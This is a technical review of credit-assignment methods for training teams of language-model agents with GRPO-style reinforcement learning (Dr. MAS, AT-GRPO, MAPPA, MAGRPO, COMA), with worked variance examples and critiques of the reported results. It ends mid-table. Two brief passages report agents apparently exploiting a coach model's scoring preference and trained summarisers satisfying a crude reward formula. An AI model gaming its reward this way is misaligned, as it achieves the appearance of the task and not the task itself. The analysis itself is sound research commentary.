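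A separate ablation replaces the turn-by-turn returns with one total for the whole match. Yuan and colleagues describe removing the two components "sequentially", which could mean that the second test removed both. The labels in the appendix suggest that each test removed only one. If so, the study separates the effect of player groups from that of turn-level returns. But then no run removes both, so the study can't show how much the two effects overlap or how much better MARSHAL is than the naive version of GRPO it started from.

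Going back from turn-level returns to totals lowered the noughts-and-crosses specialist's Mini Hanabi score from 2.019 to 1.392, but the Hanabi specialist's only from 2.222 to 2.128. This is puzzling because the choice should matter much more in Hanabi, where points arrive during play. In noughts and crosses, the result comes only at the end, so the return from every turn includes the same win or loss and differs from the total only through small rewards for valid formatting and short responses. Turn-level returns may have helped the noughts-and-crosses specialist mostly by giving each turn credit for its own brevity, which would again make response length part of the explanation.

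## Dr. MAS and teams whose agents see different rewards

In a cooperative team, every agent gets the same final reward, so one baseline is enough for the whole team if all agents act equally often in every episode, as the players in Hanabi roughly do. But many teams call one agent every time and another only when the case is difficult. The second agent's episodes fail more often than the team's episodes overall, even if that agent does its own job well.

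Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Dr. MAS* that when an agent's rewards differ from its teammates', comparing them with the team's average can make the agent's updates too large. They instead normalize each agent's rewards using that agent's own mean and standard deviation.

### One reward, different averages

One team in Dr. MAS answers questions using a search engine. A verifier checks whether the team has enough information. If not, a search agent writes a query, and the verifier checks again. Once there is enough, an answer agent writes the final answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a small deduction for invalid actions. Ordinary GRPO calculates one advantage for the whole rollout and applies it to everything any agent wrote in it.

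Suppose the team attempts an easy question ten times. In eight rollouts, the verifier sends the question straight to the answer agent, and all eight answers are correct. In each of the other two, the verifier calls the search agent once, and one rollout succeeds while the other fails. The team's mean reward is 0.9 and its standard deviation is 0.3, but the search agent's mean over its two rollouts is 0.5.

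| Search agent's query | Advantage with the team's statistics | Advantage with its own statistics |
|---|---|---|
| In the successful rollout | +0.33 | +1 |
| In the failed rollout | −3 | −1 |

Both versions favour the successful query. Using the team's statistics also lowers the two advantages by 1.33 on average, because the verifier called the search agent on cases that went worse than usual. As with pooled roles in a game, this shift cancels over many groups but adds noise to each one.

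An agent's mean can also differ from the team's even when every rollout uses the agent. If one rollout succeeds after the agent makes one query and another fails after it makes three, the team succeeds half the time, but only one of the agent's four queries belongs to a successful rollout.

### How much larger the updates become

The main lemma in *Dr. MAS* measures this effect. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the same quantities over all the calls to agent $k$. Let $z$ be the parameter change that would make one of the agent's outputs more likely. The agent's contribution to the gradient from that output is $g = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}z$, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty. Its average squared size is

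$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[\|g\|^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_k\big[\|z\|^2\big]\;\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \Delta_k$$

The proof has two steps. First, the average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance, which is $\Delta_k$ here. Second, the average of $(R-\mu)^2$ over the agent's calls is $\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\mu)^2$, by the identity Li and colleagues use for role baselines.

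In the example, the fraction is $(0.25 + 0.16)/0.09 = 4.56$. The table gives its value for other success rates, with rewards of 0 and 1:

| Team's success rate | Agent's calls succeed 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1.76 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 6.33 | 4.56 | 2.78 | 1.00 |

When the team succeeds half the time, the factor is always 1, because every reward is 0.5 away from the team's mean no matter which rollouts the agent took part in. When one result is much rarer than the other, the rarer result gets a much larger advantage, and agents that work mostly in the rollouts with that result get inflated updates.

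An agent that handles difficult cases is therefore at risk mainly on easy questions. On a hard question where the team succeeds 10% of the time and the agent's calls succeed 5% of the time, the factor is 0.56, so the agent's updates are smaller than normal.

Feng and colleagues add that if the factor grows towards infinity during training, so does the gradient. They acknowledge that this doesn't literally happen in practice. It can't happen with a fixed group size, because no squared normalised advantage in a group of $N$ rollouts can exceed $N-1$, and so neither can the factor. The limit is 7 for groups of eight and 4 for groups of five. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) makes a similar point about GRPO on mathematics: with right-or-wrong rewards and at most 16 rollouts, the standard deviation of a mixed group is at least 0.24, which limits how much dividing by it can rescale the advantages.

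Most of the inflation in the example comes from that division. Without it, the search agent's average squared advantage would be 0.41 with the team's mean and 0.25 with its own mean. Subtracting the mean without dividing, as in Dr. GRPO, would therefore avoid very large advantages even if the agents shared a single baseline.

### Statistics for each agent

Dr. MAS replaces the team's statistics with the agent's own:

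$$A^{i,k} = \frac{R^i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The mean and standard deviation are computed over calls, not rollouts, so a rollout that calls an agent three times counts three times. This matches the training objective, which also averages over the agent's calls. Suppose the search agent makes one query in a rollout that succeeds and three in a rollout that fails. The mean is 0.25, so the successful query gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, which add up to zero. If each rollout counted once, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5. The successful query would then get +1 and the other three −1 each, which add up to −2 and give the agent's queries a net downward push.

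When an agent's rewards are normalized with their own mean and standard deviation, its average squared advantage is 1 if the rewards vary and 0 if they don't. An agent called only once in a group therefore learns nothing from that group, although GRPO might have given it a large advantage. Little is lost, because there was no other call to compare with, but rarely called agents have fewer usable groups than the team as a whole.

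The remedy does not remove the covariance term. Feng and colleagues argue that this term is usually small, because the reward measures the final result while $z$ depends mainly on the randomness of individual tokens. They say this holds empirically but give no measurements. Li and colleagues make a similar assumption for games, and it could fail here for the same reason.

Suppose the failed query in the example has a squared gradient size of 3 and the successful one has a size of 1. The main term of the lemma is $2 \times 4.56 = 9.1$, but the true average is $(3 \times 9 + 1 \times 0.11)/2 = 13.6$, so the covariance adds about 50% to the main term. With the agent's own statistics, both squared advantages are 1 and the average is 2. The covariance disappears only because the agent succeeds exactly half the time. If it succeeded 90% of the time, its failures would again have squared advantages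 of 9.

Equalising the advantages does not equalise the agents' gradients either, because $\|z\|^2$ can differ from one agent to another.

### Results on mathematics and search

Feng and colleagues compared Dr. MAS with GRPO on the search team and on a mathematics team. On the mathematics team, a solver proposes an answer and a verifier accepts it or asks for a revision, for at most two rounds. They trained the mathematics teams from Qwen3 models with a group size of eight, and the search teams from Qwen2.5 models with a group size of five. In some runs all agents shared one model, and in others each agent had its own separately trained copy.

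The table shows avg@16, the average accuracy over 16 answers to each question, across six mathematics benchmarks or seven question-answering benchmarks. The single agent is a model trained with GRPO to work alone.

| Task and model | Single agent | Shared, GRPO | Shared, Dr. MAS | Separate, GRPO | Separate, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
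| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS scored higher in all eight comparisons. Averaged over the four comparisons for each task, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 60.8% in mathematics (3.2 points) and from 34.7% to 40.0% in search (5.3 points). The paper's headline gains of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search are these same increases in relative terms.

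Three-quarters of the total gain in search comes from one comparison, in which the GRPO run with separate 7B models collapsed to 28.0%. The average gain in the other three was 1.8 points. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear how often GRPO would collapse this way. The smaller gains do have some independent support. When Feng and colleagues added agent-specific statistics to GSPO, another group-based method, the score of the 3B search team with separate models rose from 34.0% to 37.1%.

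Dr. MAS suggests that its remedy matters more when agents have separate models, because their behaviour can then diverge further. The results on search tasks, and on mathematics with the smaller model, fit this. On mathematics with the larger model, Qwen3-8B, however, the gain was 4.5 points when agents shared a model and 2.6 when they had separate ones.

In the run that collapsed, the search agent's gradient norm rose above 80 and then became undefined, and the team stopped calling the search agent. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the high gradient norms. Since the verifier decides whether to search, the search agent plausibly broke first and the verifier then learned not to call it. This failure would persist because the verifier gains nothing by calling a broken search agent, and the search agent gets no data to recover from if it is never called.

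GRPO also produced gradient spikes in the runs that did not collapse. In the 3B search team with separate models, the search agent had the largest spikes, and Dr. MAS kept all three agents' gradients lower and smoother. GRPO still finished only 2.4 points behind Dr. MAS, so frequent spikes don't always ruin a run.

The lemma explains only part of this. With groups of five, the factor is at most 4, so the mismatch can at most double the typical size of an output's contribution to the gradient. A norm above 80 probably also needed larger values of $z$, contributions that all pointed in the same direction, or damage that built up over many updates.

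The limit is even tighter in mathematics, where every rollout calls each agent once or twice. The factor is at most $(2 \times 7 + 7 \times \tfrac{1}{7})/9 = 1.67$, when seven rollouts succeed after one call and the eighth fails after two, and this would increase the typical contribution by only 29%. Feng and colleagues still found clear gradient spikes under GRPO in mathematics, and gains of up to 4.5 points from Dr. MAS, so something other than differences between the agents' average rewards probably contributes there too.

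### Mean or standard deviation

Feng and colleagues tested each of the two parts of the remedy on its own, using the search team with separate 7B models, where GRPO collapsed. The last column gives the inflation factor each version would have in the earlier example, where the team succeeds 90% of the time and the agent's calls succeed 50% of the time.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Search accuracy | Factor in the example |
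|---|---|---|---|
| Team's | Team's | 28.0% | 4.56 |
| Agent's | Team's | 39.1% | 2.78 |
| Team's | Agent's | 42.9% | 1.64 |
| Agent's | Agent's | 43.8% | 1.00 |

Accuracy rises as the factor falls, as the lemma would predict. Changing the standard deviation helped more than changing the mean, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the agents' rewards differ more in standard deviation than in mean. With right-or-wrong rewards, however, the mean determines the standard deviation, so the two differences are not separate.

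The order in the table doesn't always hold. If the team succeeded 90% of the time and the agent's calls only 10%, changing the mean alone would reduce the factor to 1, while changing the standard deviation alone would leave it at 8.1. The gap of 0.9 points between the last two versions is too small to be reliable without repeated runs.

The ablation doesn't test the simplest alternative, which is not to divide by a standard deviation. If the division causes most of the inflation, skipping it might also have prevented the collapse. It would also avoid a side effect of Dr. MAS. When agents share one model, dividing by each agent's standard deviation changes how much weight each agent has in the shared update, much as it reweights opponents in a game.

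### Teammates' luck

Agent-specific statistics adjust for an agent's average reward, but they don't correct the credit it gets for individual rollouts. Suppose a search agent finds the right page in two rollouts and the answer agent misreads it in one of them. Both search queries were good, but one gets a positive advantage and the other a negative one. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment across agents and turns among the problems that Dr. MAS does not solve.

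This problem can be large in a team that votes. Suppose three agents answer independently, each is right 60% of the time, and the team succeeds if at least two are right, which happens 64.8% of the time. An agent is rewarded with probability 0.84 if its vote is correct, and with probability 0.36 if its vote is wrong, because the other two agents may both be right. A correct vote therefore raises an agent's expected reward by 0.48, not 1. About 76% of the variance in each agent's reward comes from its teammates' answers, and 22% of the rewarded votes are wrong. Dr. MAS changes nothing here because each agent has the same average reward as the team.

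Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained teams of this kind with agent-specific normalisation. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, and ran each configuration once. In one workflow, three voters answer and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers. Wrong and unfinished answers were often rewarded because the team succeeded.

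They then repeated one voting run but scored each voter on its own answer. The voters still ended up less accurate than a model trained alone, though the gap late in training was smaller than with the shared reward. Chance variation in teammates' answers therefore explains only part of the gap.

All the trained teams did better than the same teams without training, but that is a weak comparison. Zeng and colleagues also placed a model they had trained alone in every role. It matched or beat the trained voting teams and the teams in which an orchestrator directs several workers. Only the trained teams of a generator and an evaluator with separate models beat it, and not in every setting. Feng and colleagues compared their teams with a single agent, so their results do not show how much of the gain required joint training.

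The experiments also confirm that roles with equal advantages can contribute unequally to the gradient. When the roles shared one model, training averaged the loss over the tokens of each output, so a short verdict carried as much weight as a solution thousands of tokens long. In mathematics, the role that makes the final decision writes much shorter outputs than the problem-solving roles. It contributed well over its proportional share of the gradient, and the problem-solving roles learned slowly. For the 1.7B voting team, the best accuracy was 46.5% with a shared model and 50.9% with separate ones. After Zeng and colleagues reweighted the loss by each role's average length, the shared model learned almost as fast as the separate ones and reached a similar peak.

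A different problem arose when the voters and the aggregator were separate models. The three voters shared one set of trainable weights, which received three optimiser steps for every one the aggregator received. Accuracy later declined as the voters' outputs became more random. Merging the three steps into one delayed the decline. Normalising the rewards for each agent doesn't fix this problem or the uneven gradient shares, because neither comes from the rewards.

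### Other ways to assign credit in 2026

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) gives each subagent in a research team its own advantage, while the main agent keeps the team's. This is meant to avoid penalising helpful subagents when the team fails and reinforcing harmful ones when it succeeds. The method also normalises the subagents' contributions so that a rollout with more subagents does not automatically produce a larger update. According to Zeng and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2.5 instead froze the subagents while training the orchestrator, partly because it was unclear which agent deserved the credit.

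*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) normalises over the whole training batch instead of within GRPO groups. It argues that comparisons within a group are ill-defined for a team, because an agent's input depends on what earlier agents wrote, even when all rollouts start from the same problem. The different inputs do add noise, but they don't add bias, because they are fixed before the agent acts. A batch also mixes problems of different difficulty, which GRPO groups keep separate. A closer comparison would group outputs by agent and turn, as AT-GRPO does, or subtract a baseline that accounts for the teammates' actions, as COMA does.

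Some systems still apply the rollout's advantage to every agent. *ExRole* (2026) also adds a separate term for the reward that follows each turn, and applies that term only to the role that acted. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) uses the rollout's advantage for every local decision in networks where agents can contact only their neighbours. The agents must find tools that other agents own and combine the results. After GRPO training of a fine-tuned model, the success rate fell from 0.8% to 0.5%, while the score for efficient use of the network rose from 36.3 to 56.6.

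Cheng and colleagues do not attribute the low success rate to shared credit. A simpler explanation is that successes are too rare to learn from. At a success rate of 0.8%, a group of eight rollouts would contain a success only about 6% of the time. Most reward differences within a group would therefore come from the collaboration and efficiency parts of the reward, which would provide little information about how to solve the task, whichever agent gets the credit.

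## AT-GRPO and comparing actions taken from the same state

Dr. MAS compares an agent's calls only with one another, but those calls may start from very different states. Suppose one agent writes a program, another writes tests for it, and both revise their work when the program fails a test. In four attempts at the same problem, the coder starts from the same prompt. By the second turn, its prompt contains the program and test written in that attempt, so the four answers being compared respond to different prompts. A coder that received a misleading test may score below average no matter how sensibly it revises.

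*STRONGER-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AT-GRPO, or agent- and turn-wise GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt as it comes up during the episode. Grouping ordinary rollouts by prompt would not help, because almost every prompt after the first turn occurs only once, and a response in a group of one always has an advantage of zero.

The AT-GRPO paper also claims that averaging over different histories biases the advantages and destabilises training. But with a mean-only or leave-one-out baseline, different histories add noise rather than bias, just as mixed opponents do. Many systems, including the one by Cheng and colleagues, are trained with this noise anyway.

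### Branching at every response

AT-GRPO runs one episode per problem. Each time an agent has to respond, the trainer does the following:

1. It samples $K$ candidate responses from the agent, all to exactly the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues use $K = 4$.
2. It scores each candidate with a team reward plus a local reward for the agent's own job.
3. It computes advantages within this group and stores them under a key made from the problem instance, the agent and the turn.
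4. It carries out the candidate with the highest score. The next agent sees only that one, and the others stay in the training data without a continuation.

The problem instance in the key matters as much as the agent and turn. Only one branch of each instance continues, so the key identifies a single prompt. If a group contained all the coder's second-turn responses from separate rollouts, the responses would share a role and turn but follow different histories.

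In coding, the team reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward consists mostly of this share, while the tester's depends mainly on whether a known correct solution passes the tester's tests. If the trainer scores the tester's four candidates alongside the same program, all four get the same team reward. Subtracting the group average then removes it, so the tester learns only from its local reward.

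### What a shared state removes

In this tree, the tester's message is accurate half the time, and the coder revises carefully half the time. Each percentage is the chance that the team eventually succeeds.

```
Problem
├── accurate message
│   ├── careful revision ──> later turns ──> 90%
│   └── hasty revision ────> later turns ──> 70%
└── misleading message
    ├── careful revision ──> later turns ──> 30%
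    └── hasty revision ────> later turns ──> 10%
```

Let $h$ be the history the coder sees and $a$ its revision. The variance of the final reward has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_h\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid h]\big)}_{\text{before: }0.09} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{Var}_a(\mathbb{E}[R\mid h,a])\big]}_{\text{the revision: }0.01} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid h,a)\big]}_{\text{after: }0.15}$$

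The team succeeds 80% of the time after an accurate message and 20% after a misleading one. Both rates differ from the overall average of 0.5 by 0.3, so the message contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance. Comparing only revisions that follow the same message removes this part but leaves the 0.15, because two equally careful revisions may still meet different replies from the tester. With a leave-one-out baseline and four candidates, the variance of the advantage falls from 0.33 to 0.21. The choice of revision, which the coder needs to learn about, accounts for only 4% of the variance before the comparison is restricted to the same message and 6% afterward.

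AT-GRPO scores each candidate response before the next agent acts, so later turns add no variance to that score. However, the score also misses any effect the response has on those turns. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, the only solution may require pushing a box off its square to let another one through. That push would lower the immediate score.

To deal with this, Zhao and colleagues assume that a higher immediate score never means a lower chance of eventual success, and from this they prove that always taking the top-scoring action is optimal. Their proof also requires candidates with equal scores to be equally likely to lead to success, which the assumption does not guarantee. Ties are common when the score is coarse, for example when a response is scored only as right or wrong.

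Carrying out the best candidate also changes which histories the agents see. If half of all responses are good, the best of four is good 94% of the time. In an episode with two agents and four turns, the seven responses before the last one are all good 64% of the time in training, compared with less than 1% without selection. In a deployed team, each agent produces only one candidate per turn and has no reference tests to choose with, so the team will encounter flawed histories more often than in training. The gap narrows as good responses become more common, but the agents may get little practice at recovering from each other's mistakes.

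### Counting the generations

With two agents, four turns and four candidates per agent at each turn, AT-GRPO generates 32 responses per problem. Four ordinary rollouts of the same length also contain 32 responses, so the branching needs no more generation than GRPO with groups of four. The ordinary rollouts provide four complete episodes, whereas AT-GRPO provides one, plus 24 responses that it does not continue from.

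Immediate scoring makes the method practical, because waiting for each candidate's final result would require generating far more responses. Playing every candidate to the end once would take $4 \times (8 + 7 + \dots + 1) = 144$ responses, and continuing every branch would produce $4^8 = 65{,}536$ different endings.

Using a team instead of a single agent has a more noticeable effect on the time per iteration. On coding problems, Zhao and colleagues measured about 8 minutes of generation and 2 of training per iteration for the two-agent team, compared with 4 and 1 for a single agent that answers once. In games, generation time fell from 2.8 to 1.5 minutes because the team solved the puzzles in fewer turns.

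### How much of the gain comes from the grouping

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters for 150 steps. The planning task, Plan-Path, requires a route across a 10×10 grid with obstacles. They also used a 6×6 Sokoban, a 4×4 Sudoku, three coding benchmarks and three mathematics benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three benchmarks for coding and mathematics:

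| Model and task | Single agent, GRPO | Team, untrained | Team, GRPO | Team, AT-GRPO, shared model | Team, AT-GRPO, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Sokoban | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| 8B, Plan-Path | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| 8B, Sudoku | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| 8B, coding | 24.9 | 30.0 | 24.9 | 31.4 | 32.6 |
| 8B, mathematics | 33.3 | 41.0 | 37.7 | 47.3 | 51.2 |
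| 1.7B, Sokoban | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| 1.7B, Plan-Path | 11.0 | 10.0 | 82.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| 1.7B, Sudoku | 29.0 | 69.0 | 87.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 1.7B, coding | 12.9 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| 1.7B, mathematics | 13.5 | 20.7 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 22.3 |

*STRONGER-MAS* reports as its main result that AT-GRPO raises the larger model's accuracy on long-horizon planning from 14.0–47.0% with single-agent training to 96.0–99.5%. The first range covers Sokoban and Plan-Path, but the 99.5% is a Sudoku score, and the single agent already reached 54% on Sudoku. The paper also reports that AT-GRPO outperforms the GRPO-trained single agent by an average of 3.87 to 7.62 points in coding and 9.0 to 17.93 points in mathematics.

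All of these comparisons change the workflow and the training method together. The workflow alone makes a large difference, because one member of the planning team writes code and passes its output to the other. Zhao and colleagues found that the coding agent learned to write standard search algorithms, while its partner learned to check the results and turn them into moves. They describe the single agent as only choosing moves, so part of the planning gain may come from being able to run a search program.

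Comparing AT-GRPO with a team trained with ordinary GRPO holds the workflow fixed, and the gains in this comparison are much more mixed. On Sokoban with the 8B model, AT-GRPO raised accuracy from 30% to at least 96%. On Plan-Path and Sudoku with the same model, GRPO had already reached 96% and 99%, so the new grouping could add almost nothing. With the 1.7B model, it added 14 or 15 points on Plan-Path and about 10 on Sokoban. In mathematics with the 8B model, nearly eight points of the 18-point gain come from putting an untrained model into a team, and the other ten come from AT-GRPO.

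Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of grouping, because AT-GRPO also continues from the best candidate, a step with no equivalent in ordinary GRPO, and scores responses before the episode ends. A run that continued from a randomly chosen candidate would show how much the selection contributes. The tables also have no error bars, and AIME 2024, where the mathematics gain is largest, has only 30 problems. The untrained team solved 11 of them, the GRPO team 10, and the AT-GRPO team with separate models 17.

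With the 8B model, GRPO lowered the team's scores on all six coding and mathematics benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the mixed histories. But the smaller model's histories also diverged, and its score fell on only one benchmark. In *MAS-OPD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained two-agent teams from Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in a similar workflow where the agents revise their answers until they agree. Over five runs with different seeds, GRPO raised the mean score on all six benchmarks for both models, by an average of 2.6 points for the 1.7B model and 5.1 for the 4B model. Mixed histories evidently don't prevent a team from improving, though AT-GRPO might have improved these teams further.

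In *STRONGER-MAS*, Zhao and colleagues also trained the two 1.7B agents for Plan-Path separately and then combined them. The pair reached 16%, against 96% for agents trained together, so the agents need to learn to work with each other.

The other experiment tests whether AT-GRPO depends on hints in the reward. The usual Plan-Path reward, for example, uses a program that knows the shortest path. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only final success and valid formatting, the 8B team still scored 93% on Sokoban, 89% on Plan-Path and 99.5% on Sudoku. They compare these results only with untrained systems, so the experiment does not show how GRPO would do with the same rewards. The paper also does not explain how the trainer decides whether a candidate would have succeeded when three of every four never reach the end of an episode. The same question arises in mathematics, where the team reward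 depends on the final answer.

### Normalising over the whole batch

*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* addresses the same problem without comparing responses to the same prompt. Its method, MAPPA, uses a larger language model as a coach that scores every action from 0 to 10. The coach sees the agent's role, its inputs, its output and the result of running its code. The trainer uses the REINFORCE++ algorithm, adding each action's score to the scores of later actions and normalising the totals over all agents and problems in the batch.

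The paper considers restoring identical prompts by freezing the earlier agents' output and training one agent at a time. It rejects this because each agent would need its own set of rollouts and the agents could not adapt to each other during training. AT-GRPO largely avoids both objections because it branches at every agent within a single episode and updates all of them. The paper's other argument for batch-wide normalisation is that it reduces the noise in the coach's scores.

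In the tree, a batch mean would keep the whole 0.09 and add the variance between easy and hard problems. But it has very little sampling error, which matters because MAPPA runs each problem only twice. A leave-one-out baseline would use just one other rollout, doubling the variance within a problem. The batch mean is therefore less noisy if the variance between problems is smaller than the variance between attempts at the same problem.

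MAPPA also leaves some of the adjustment for history to the coach. If an agent fails because an earlier one did not save a file, the coach is supposed to give the low score to the earlier agent. This adjustment is only partial, since the coach's guidelines for data-science tasks still prescribe a score of 2 or 3 for an agent whose code crashed because of an upstream failure.

A batch mean can leave in score differences between types of task, as the data-science results show. Three agents prepared data, trained a model and made predictions, on tasks that asked for either a category or a number. The coach scored every agent higher on the numerical tasks, by 0.5 to 1.8 points. This difference again adds noise rather than bias, because the agents do not choose their tasks. Using a separate mean for each problem would have removed it.

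Performance on the two kinds of task diverged. After 11 passes through the training tasks, successful runs had risen from 7 to 9 of 16 on tasks with categories and from 5 to 7 of 8 on numerical tasks. After 21 passes, successful runs had fallen back to 7 on tasks with categories but remained at 7 on numerical tasks. The paper suggests that the agents had learned to exploit the coach's preference, but a change of two runs is weak evidence for that.

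In mathematics, MAPPA raised a Qwen3-4B team from 49.2% to 66.7% on AIME 2025 and from 78.1% to 85.9% on problems from the easier AMC. These scores come from the best checkpoints of single runs, tested on 30 AIME and 32 AMC problems. The paper reports no GRPO run, so its results support training with a coach but do not show whether normalising over the batch is better than normalising within groups.

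### Scoring joint responses with MAGRPO

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep whole rollouts in the group and treat the agents' combined output as one response. In their method, MAGRPO, every agent responds at each turn in each of $G$ parallel rollouts. All agents in rollout $g$ receive the same advantage:

$$A_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_t^{(j)}$$

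Here $R_t^{(g)}$ is the sum of the team's rewards from turn $t$ onwards. Like Dr. GRPO, MAGRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

On the first turn, each agent has the same prompt in every rollout, but its teammates' responses vary. Suppose one agent writes a helper function while another writes the main function, neither sees the other's work, and the program passes only if both functions are good. If each agent writes a good function half the time, the program passes 25% of the time. It passes half the time when the main function is good and never when it is bad, so the quality of the main function explains only a third of the variance in that agent's reward. The other two-thirds comes from the helper function.

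A trainer could reduce this noise without generating more functions. Four helper functions and four main functions can form 16 programs, and MAGRPO tests four of them. Testing all 16 would let the trainer score each main function by its average result with the same four helpers. This works only when the agents respond simultaneously. It also works for only one turn, because 16 programs would lead to 16 different continuations.

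From the second turn on, the histories in MAGRPO's groups also differ, so the group mean is an average over $G$ different histories, although the paper describes it as an estimate of the expected return from the current history. All the variance in the tree therefore remains, both before and after the action.

Most of the experiments involve only one turn, where this second problem does not arise. Two Qwen2.5-Coder-3B models wrote Python functions in the way just described. The table shows the percentage of tests passed on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and on CoopHumanEval, a set chosen to be easier to divide between two agents:

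| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained 3B models | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| One 7B model | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| One 7B model, fine-tuned | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

These are averages over ten runs. The trained pair learned to work together, and it outperformed a single model of similar total size on problems that were well suited to being split between two agents. In the multi-turn version, the agents also received error reports from external tools, so its higher scores are not evidence about the baseline.

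The gains were larger in two writing tasks, but the reward there was much cruder, based on length, shared vocabulary and the number of transition words. When two Qwen3-1.7B models summarised Reddit posts, their score rose from 23.2% to 94.5% of the maximum. This shows that they learned to satisfy the formula, but their summaries may not have improved.

The MAGRPO experiments did not compare it with any other method of training a team. Zhong and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO, which had the higher mean score in 11 of 12 cases. On average, MAGRPO scored only 0.5 points above the untrained team with the 1.7B model and 2.1 points above it with the 4B model. The two methods differ in more than their baselines, since MAGRPO also omits GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy.

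## COMA and baselines that condition on the other players' actions

In MAGRPO's coding task, a good main function fails whenever the helper function is bad, and its reward then falls below the group mean. A counterfactual baseline instead compares the main function with others the agent might have written for the same helper. Researchers developed this idea in 2017 for simulated agents with a few possible moves, and theorists later calculated how much of the noise from other players it can remove.

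### How the signal shrinks as a team grows

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) analyses a game in which $N$ agents each choose A or B with equal probability, and the team earns 1 if everyone chooses A and 0 otherwise. Training should make A more likely for every agent. The trainer estimates the gradient from a single match without subtracting a baseline, so a match with zero reward leaves the agents' policies unchanged. The update points in the right direction only if all $N$ agents choose A, which has probability $0.5^N$, or 25% for two agents and about 0.1% for ten.

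Their formal statement describes a slightly different game, in which the team also earns 1 if everyone chooses B. When each player is equally likely to choose A or B, the gradient in that game is exactly zero, because A and B are equally good targets. Their proof, however, uses the reward in which the team earns 1 only if everyone chooses A.

The result also depends on leaving out the baseline. With any baseline between 0 and 1, failures move the parameters too. For example, if most agents chose B, the update makes their choices less likely, which is a step in the right direction. With ten agents, the update then points the right way in 387 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, rather than in just one, and the wrong way in 385. Learning is hardly any faster, because the right and wrong steps nearly cancel, leaving a signal that is small relative to the noise. As Lowe and colleagues note, the variance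 of the gradient falls as agents join the game, but its average falls faster.

### Holding the other agents' actions fixed

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced COMA, which gives each agent its own baseline. Let $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ be the expected reward when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$, let $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ be the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and let $h^i$ be what agent $i$ has seen. The advantage is

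$$A^i = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi^i(a' \mid h^i)\; Q\big(s, (a', \mathbf{a}^{-i})\big)$$

The sum covers every action available to the agent, weighted by the agent's probability of choosing it, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Because the agents act simultaneously, the others' actions don't depend on this agent's action, so the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient.

In the two-agent version of the game, if the partner chooses A, then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, so the baseline is 0.5. If the partner chooses B, both options are worth 0, so the baseline is also 0.

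| This agent | Partner | Reward | Advantage with group mean of 0.25 | Advantage with counterfactual baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| A | B | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| B | B | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Average square | | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.125 |

Under both baselines, A has an average advantage of +0.25 and B has −0.25, so the expected gradient is the same. With the counterfactual baseline, when one agent chooses A and its partner chooses B, only the partner gets a negative advantage. The average squared advantage is a third lower than with the other baseline.

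The benefit is smaller in larger teams than it might seem. One way to measure it is to ask how many matches a trainer has to average before the signal is as large as the noise. Since every agent chooses A half the time, this number has a simple form, shown here for exact baselines:

| Agents | No baseline ($2^N - 1$) | Group mean ($2^N - 2$) | Counterfactual baseline ($2^{N-1} - 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
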